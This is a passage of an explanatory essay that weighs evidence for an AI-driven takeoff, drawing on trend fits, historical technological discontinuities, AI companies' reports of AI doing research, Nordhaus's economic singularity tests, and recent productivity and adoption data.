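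In an online discussion of METR's data, a similar mistake made a hyperbola appear to fit the horizons better than an exponential curve. A reader noticed that the comparison fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. When both were fitted the same way, the exponential had the smaller error, 0.107 compared with 0.141.

### How often technologies jump

These patterns all depend on a change in growth showing up gradually. Technologies sometimes improve in sudden jumps instead, and a jump could carry AI past an important threshold before anyone had measured a trend. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technology and measured each one by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record normally rises by one unit a year and a new invention adds 120 units at once, the jump counts as 120 years of progress.

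*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly equaled more than a century of earlier progress, and another five equaled between ten and a hundred years. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, updated 2020) also lists 53 events that were smaller or less certain.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* reports that AI Impacts found at least one large, clear jump in 32 per cent of its trends. The group was looking for cases of sudden progress, so this figure is not the chance that any given technology will jump. The essay also gives a separate list of 50 technologies, with big discontinuities in 12 of them, or 24 per cent. If only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard, as the essay assumes, the share falls to 8 per cent. Large jumps are uncommon by either count, but not rare enough to rule out.

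AI has not made a jump of this size on Epoch's index. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate from April 2024 to September 2026 amounts to about 4.6 years of progress in 2.4 years. That puts AI about two years ahead of its old trend, far short of even the ten-year mark, and it gained those two years gradually. The jumps in the study also differ from a takeoff, in which the pace of improvement keeps rising. After a jump, a technology can go back to improving at its old pace.

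### How much of the research AI does

The most direct evidence about the loop in which AI helps build better AI comes from AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so outsiders have good reason to want an independent check.

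The 26-fold rise in Claude's share of the work over six months is a poor measure of how much the research sped up. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would take 74 per cent as long as before, which makes it about 35 per cent faster. Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the speed. This helps to explain why Anthropic could report such a large rise and still find no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The calculation would understate the effect if Claude also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The share also cannot keep growing at this rate, since it would pass 100 per cent after another two doublings.

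OpenAI's data look less dramatic. In his September 2026 essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", the technologist Ramez Naam argued that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat, which would mean they show no speed-up. Both companies' figures could be correct, because they measure different things. Researchers give AI the work it does well, so its share of the work can rise quickly even if it makes no progress on the hardest problems. Someone who expects a takeoff could also argue that scores on difficult tasks may stay flat until models become good enough and then rise suddenly.

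In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. This is stronger evidence than either, because it addresses the cause of the speed-up as well as its size. It also goes beyond what Anthropic itself had found, perhaps because progress sped up during the autumn or because the two used different methods. But a single doubling is still consistent with a one-off speed-up. Later estimates of three and then four times the old pace, again mostly because of AI, would be much better evidence of a takeoff.

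### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for a takeoff in the whole economy. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. He pointed out that cheap computing can't bring this about by itself, because people need food and other goods as well as information, and producing most things also takes labour, energy and materials. Reaching that growth rate therefore depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs.

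Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labour with capital. If it is 1.25 and the price of information capital (computers, software and the like) halves relative to wages, firms use about 2.4 times as much of it per worker, so their spending on it rises by 19 per cent relative to their spending on labour. If the elasticity is below 1, that relative spending falls as the price falls, and faster computers gradually stop mattering to the economy.

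The share of income that goes to capital matters because output grows at the rate

g(Y) = a·g(K) + (1 − a)·g(L)

where a is capital's share, g(K) is the growth of capital and g(L) is the growth of labour. If capital grows by 10 per cent a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 4 per cent when a is 0.4 and by 8 per cent when a is 0.8. Output also pays for new capital, so faster growth in output makes capital grow faster too. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time that capital's share passes 80 per cent.

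He derived seven tests from this model and applied them to American data. Nordhaus (2021) published a revised version with six main tests, some of them new. The table combines the two lists.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | About 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and no faster after 1990 | Negative |
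| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows faster than output | Capital per unit of output fell 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes most of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% of capital in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Industries that use computers show gains that statistics miss elsewhere | No broad rise in their productivity growth | Negative |
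| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at a rising rate | The yearly fall shrank from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |
| Households spend more of their money on fast-improving goods | Their spending shifted slightly the other way | Negative |

Even the two positive results implied that a singularity was decades away. Capital's share was about 40 per cent and, rising by almost half a percentage point a year, would reach 80 per cent around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

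People drew different lessons from these tests. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* stressed that the data contradicted four of the model's six predictions. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant took the tests as real evidence against an early singularity but still gave it a meaningful probability. The discussion also included the objection that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly recent data and a very specific model of technological change.

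His dates for the two positive tests also have a weakness, because he got them by extending slow past trends that would speed up in a singularity. If AI became able to replace workers in most jobs, capital's share could rise far faster than half a point a year. The tests are good evidence that no economic takeoff was under way by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about when one might start.

### The tests in 2026

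The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates this exercise monthly, using 12 American indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. In July 2026 the lab rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
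| Mild | real interest rates; information equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; energy use; two measures of how far capital replaces labour along supply chains |

To make these ratings, the economists fit a trend to each indicator's history up to 2019. They then simulate what would have happened if the trend had gone flat after 2010, with the usual ups and downs. A current value higher than in 80 per cent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one higher than in 95 per cent counts as strong.

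An indicator can therefore score as strong evidence just by continuing its upward trend from before AI mattered. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says both of its strong indicators are doing this. Six of the 12 indicators are in the top fifth, where chance alone would put two or three, but the six include several overlapping measures of capital and software. Interest rates, which the lab rated neutral in an earlier edition, can also rise because of heavy government borrowing.

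Of these data, the supply-chain measures come closest to testing whether machines are making machines. They show the share of spending on a product that ultimately pays for capital rather than labour, both at the producer and at every supplier. At 100 per cent, machines would make the product and everything needed for it without human work. The figure for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest figure for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Factories are therefore not yet close to reproducing themselves without people.

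The Stanford lab left out one of Nordhaus's tests, the amount of capital per unit of output, because its economists disagree with him about how a takeoff would change it. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise. The lab's economists think it might rise at first but would eventually fall as each machine produced more. The ratio is a poor test for a takeoff because economists don't agree on which way it should move.

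### Productivity and adoption

The best economic evidence for a change comes from American productivity in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent that year, up from an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). The government had just revised the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 down to 181,000, while output was growing at a healthy rate. Brynjolfsson argued that companies had finished an early phase of investing in AI and were starting to "harvest" the benefits.

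The revision to the job figures explains only part of this. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs, so counting 403,000 fewer workers raises measured output per worker by about 0.25 per cent.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a less hopeful explanation, that the recent rise in productivity is more like the one in 2009 than the one in the late 1990s. Productivity can rise by 3 per cent because output grows by 5 per cent and hours worked by 2, or because output stays the same and hours fall by 3. In the boom of the late 1990s, output grew by about 5 per cent a year, well above its usual 3. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell.

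Even if Brynjolfsson is right about the cause, the figures fit at most a one-off rise in productivity growth. Productivity doubles in 50 years at 1.4 per cent annual growth and in 26 years at 2.7 per cent. His lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth by July 2026. World output is still growing steadily at about 3 per cent a year, far below any definition of explosive growth.

AI may not yet be used widely enough to have a much larger effect. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* reprinted in The Nightly, reports that about 13 per cent of working-age adults used generative AI every day. The share of working hours that involved it rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent by mid-2025. If AI made those hours a third more productive, the increase in its use would raise total output per hour by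 about half a per cent. That would be useful, but it is less than half the rise Brynjolfsson found.

Surveys give conflicting results on whether use is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that the share of people who use generative AI for work fell in one recent survey but rose toward 50 per cent in two others. Figures for companies are lower. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on a Census Bureau question whose wording hadn't changed. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would pass 50 per cent in 2031.

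This looks like the ordinary spread of a new technology, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. People who expect a takeoff care more about how AI companies themselves use the technology. The labour market shows some change that the growth figures don't. Since ChatGPT appeared, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen noticeably among Americans aged 22 to 25, but not among older workers.

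### Why output may move late

Economic growth could be one of the last signs of a takeoff. Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) that AI might take over before growth had accelerated at all. He objected to Christiano's doubling test, Cotra's definition of transformative AI, and forecasts based on Roodman's curve. The curve's median date of 2047 would put transformative AI in about 2037, but he thought neither date was much help in predicting when people might lose control.

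A reader suggested looking at individual countries instead of the whole world. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure, since growth would probably accelerate there first. He still thought most of his objections applied.

Ordinary statistics also support his argument. If a country's growth rate normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year, economists need roughly 16 years of data to be confident that it has risen by half a point. They would notice a rise of five points within a year or so, but if AI's ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year. Output figures can therefore show that AI has not transformed the economy so far, but not what is happening inside an AI company this month.

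Economic data remains useful. Kokotajlo's argument explains why a takeoff might not appear in the figures, but we would also expect normal growth if no takeoff were happening. Dismissing the data would require better evidence from elsewhere, and the measurements from AI companies are still too recent and too dependent on the companies themselves to provide it.

Investment moves before output because companies pay for data centres before they earn anything from them. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high. They calculated what the firms would have to expect to justify this spending. In their model, a boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, and the chance of one is 50 per cent a year for two years,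 which implies a 75 per cent chance of at least one. This spending shows how much the firms are willing to risk, but they could be wrong, as investors in new technology often have been.

Many economists take the possibility seriously despite the weak evidence in the growth figures. In July 2026, less than two weeks after the Stanford tracker reported no decisive evidence, Brynjolfsson and three other economists released a statement that sixteen Nobel laureates signed. It warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The statement is about what AI could do, so it doesn't contradict the tracker. The statement's organisers want governments to prepare before the change is visible in the data.
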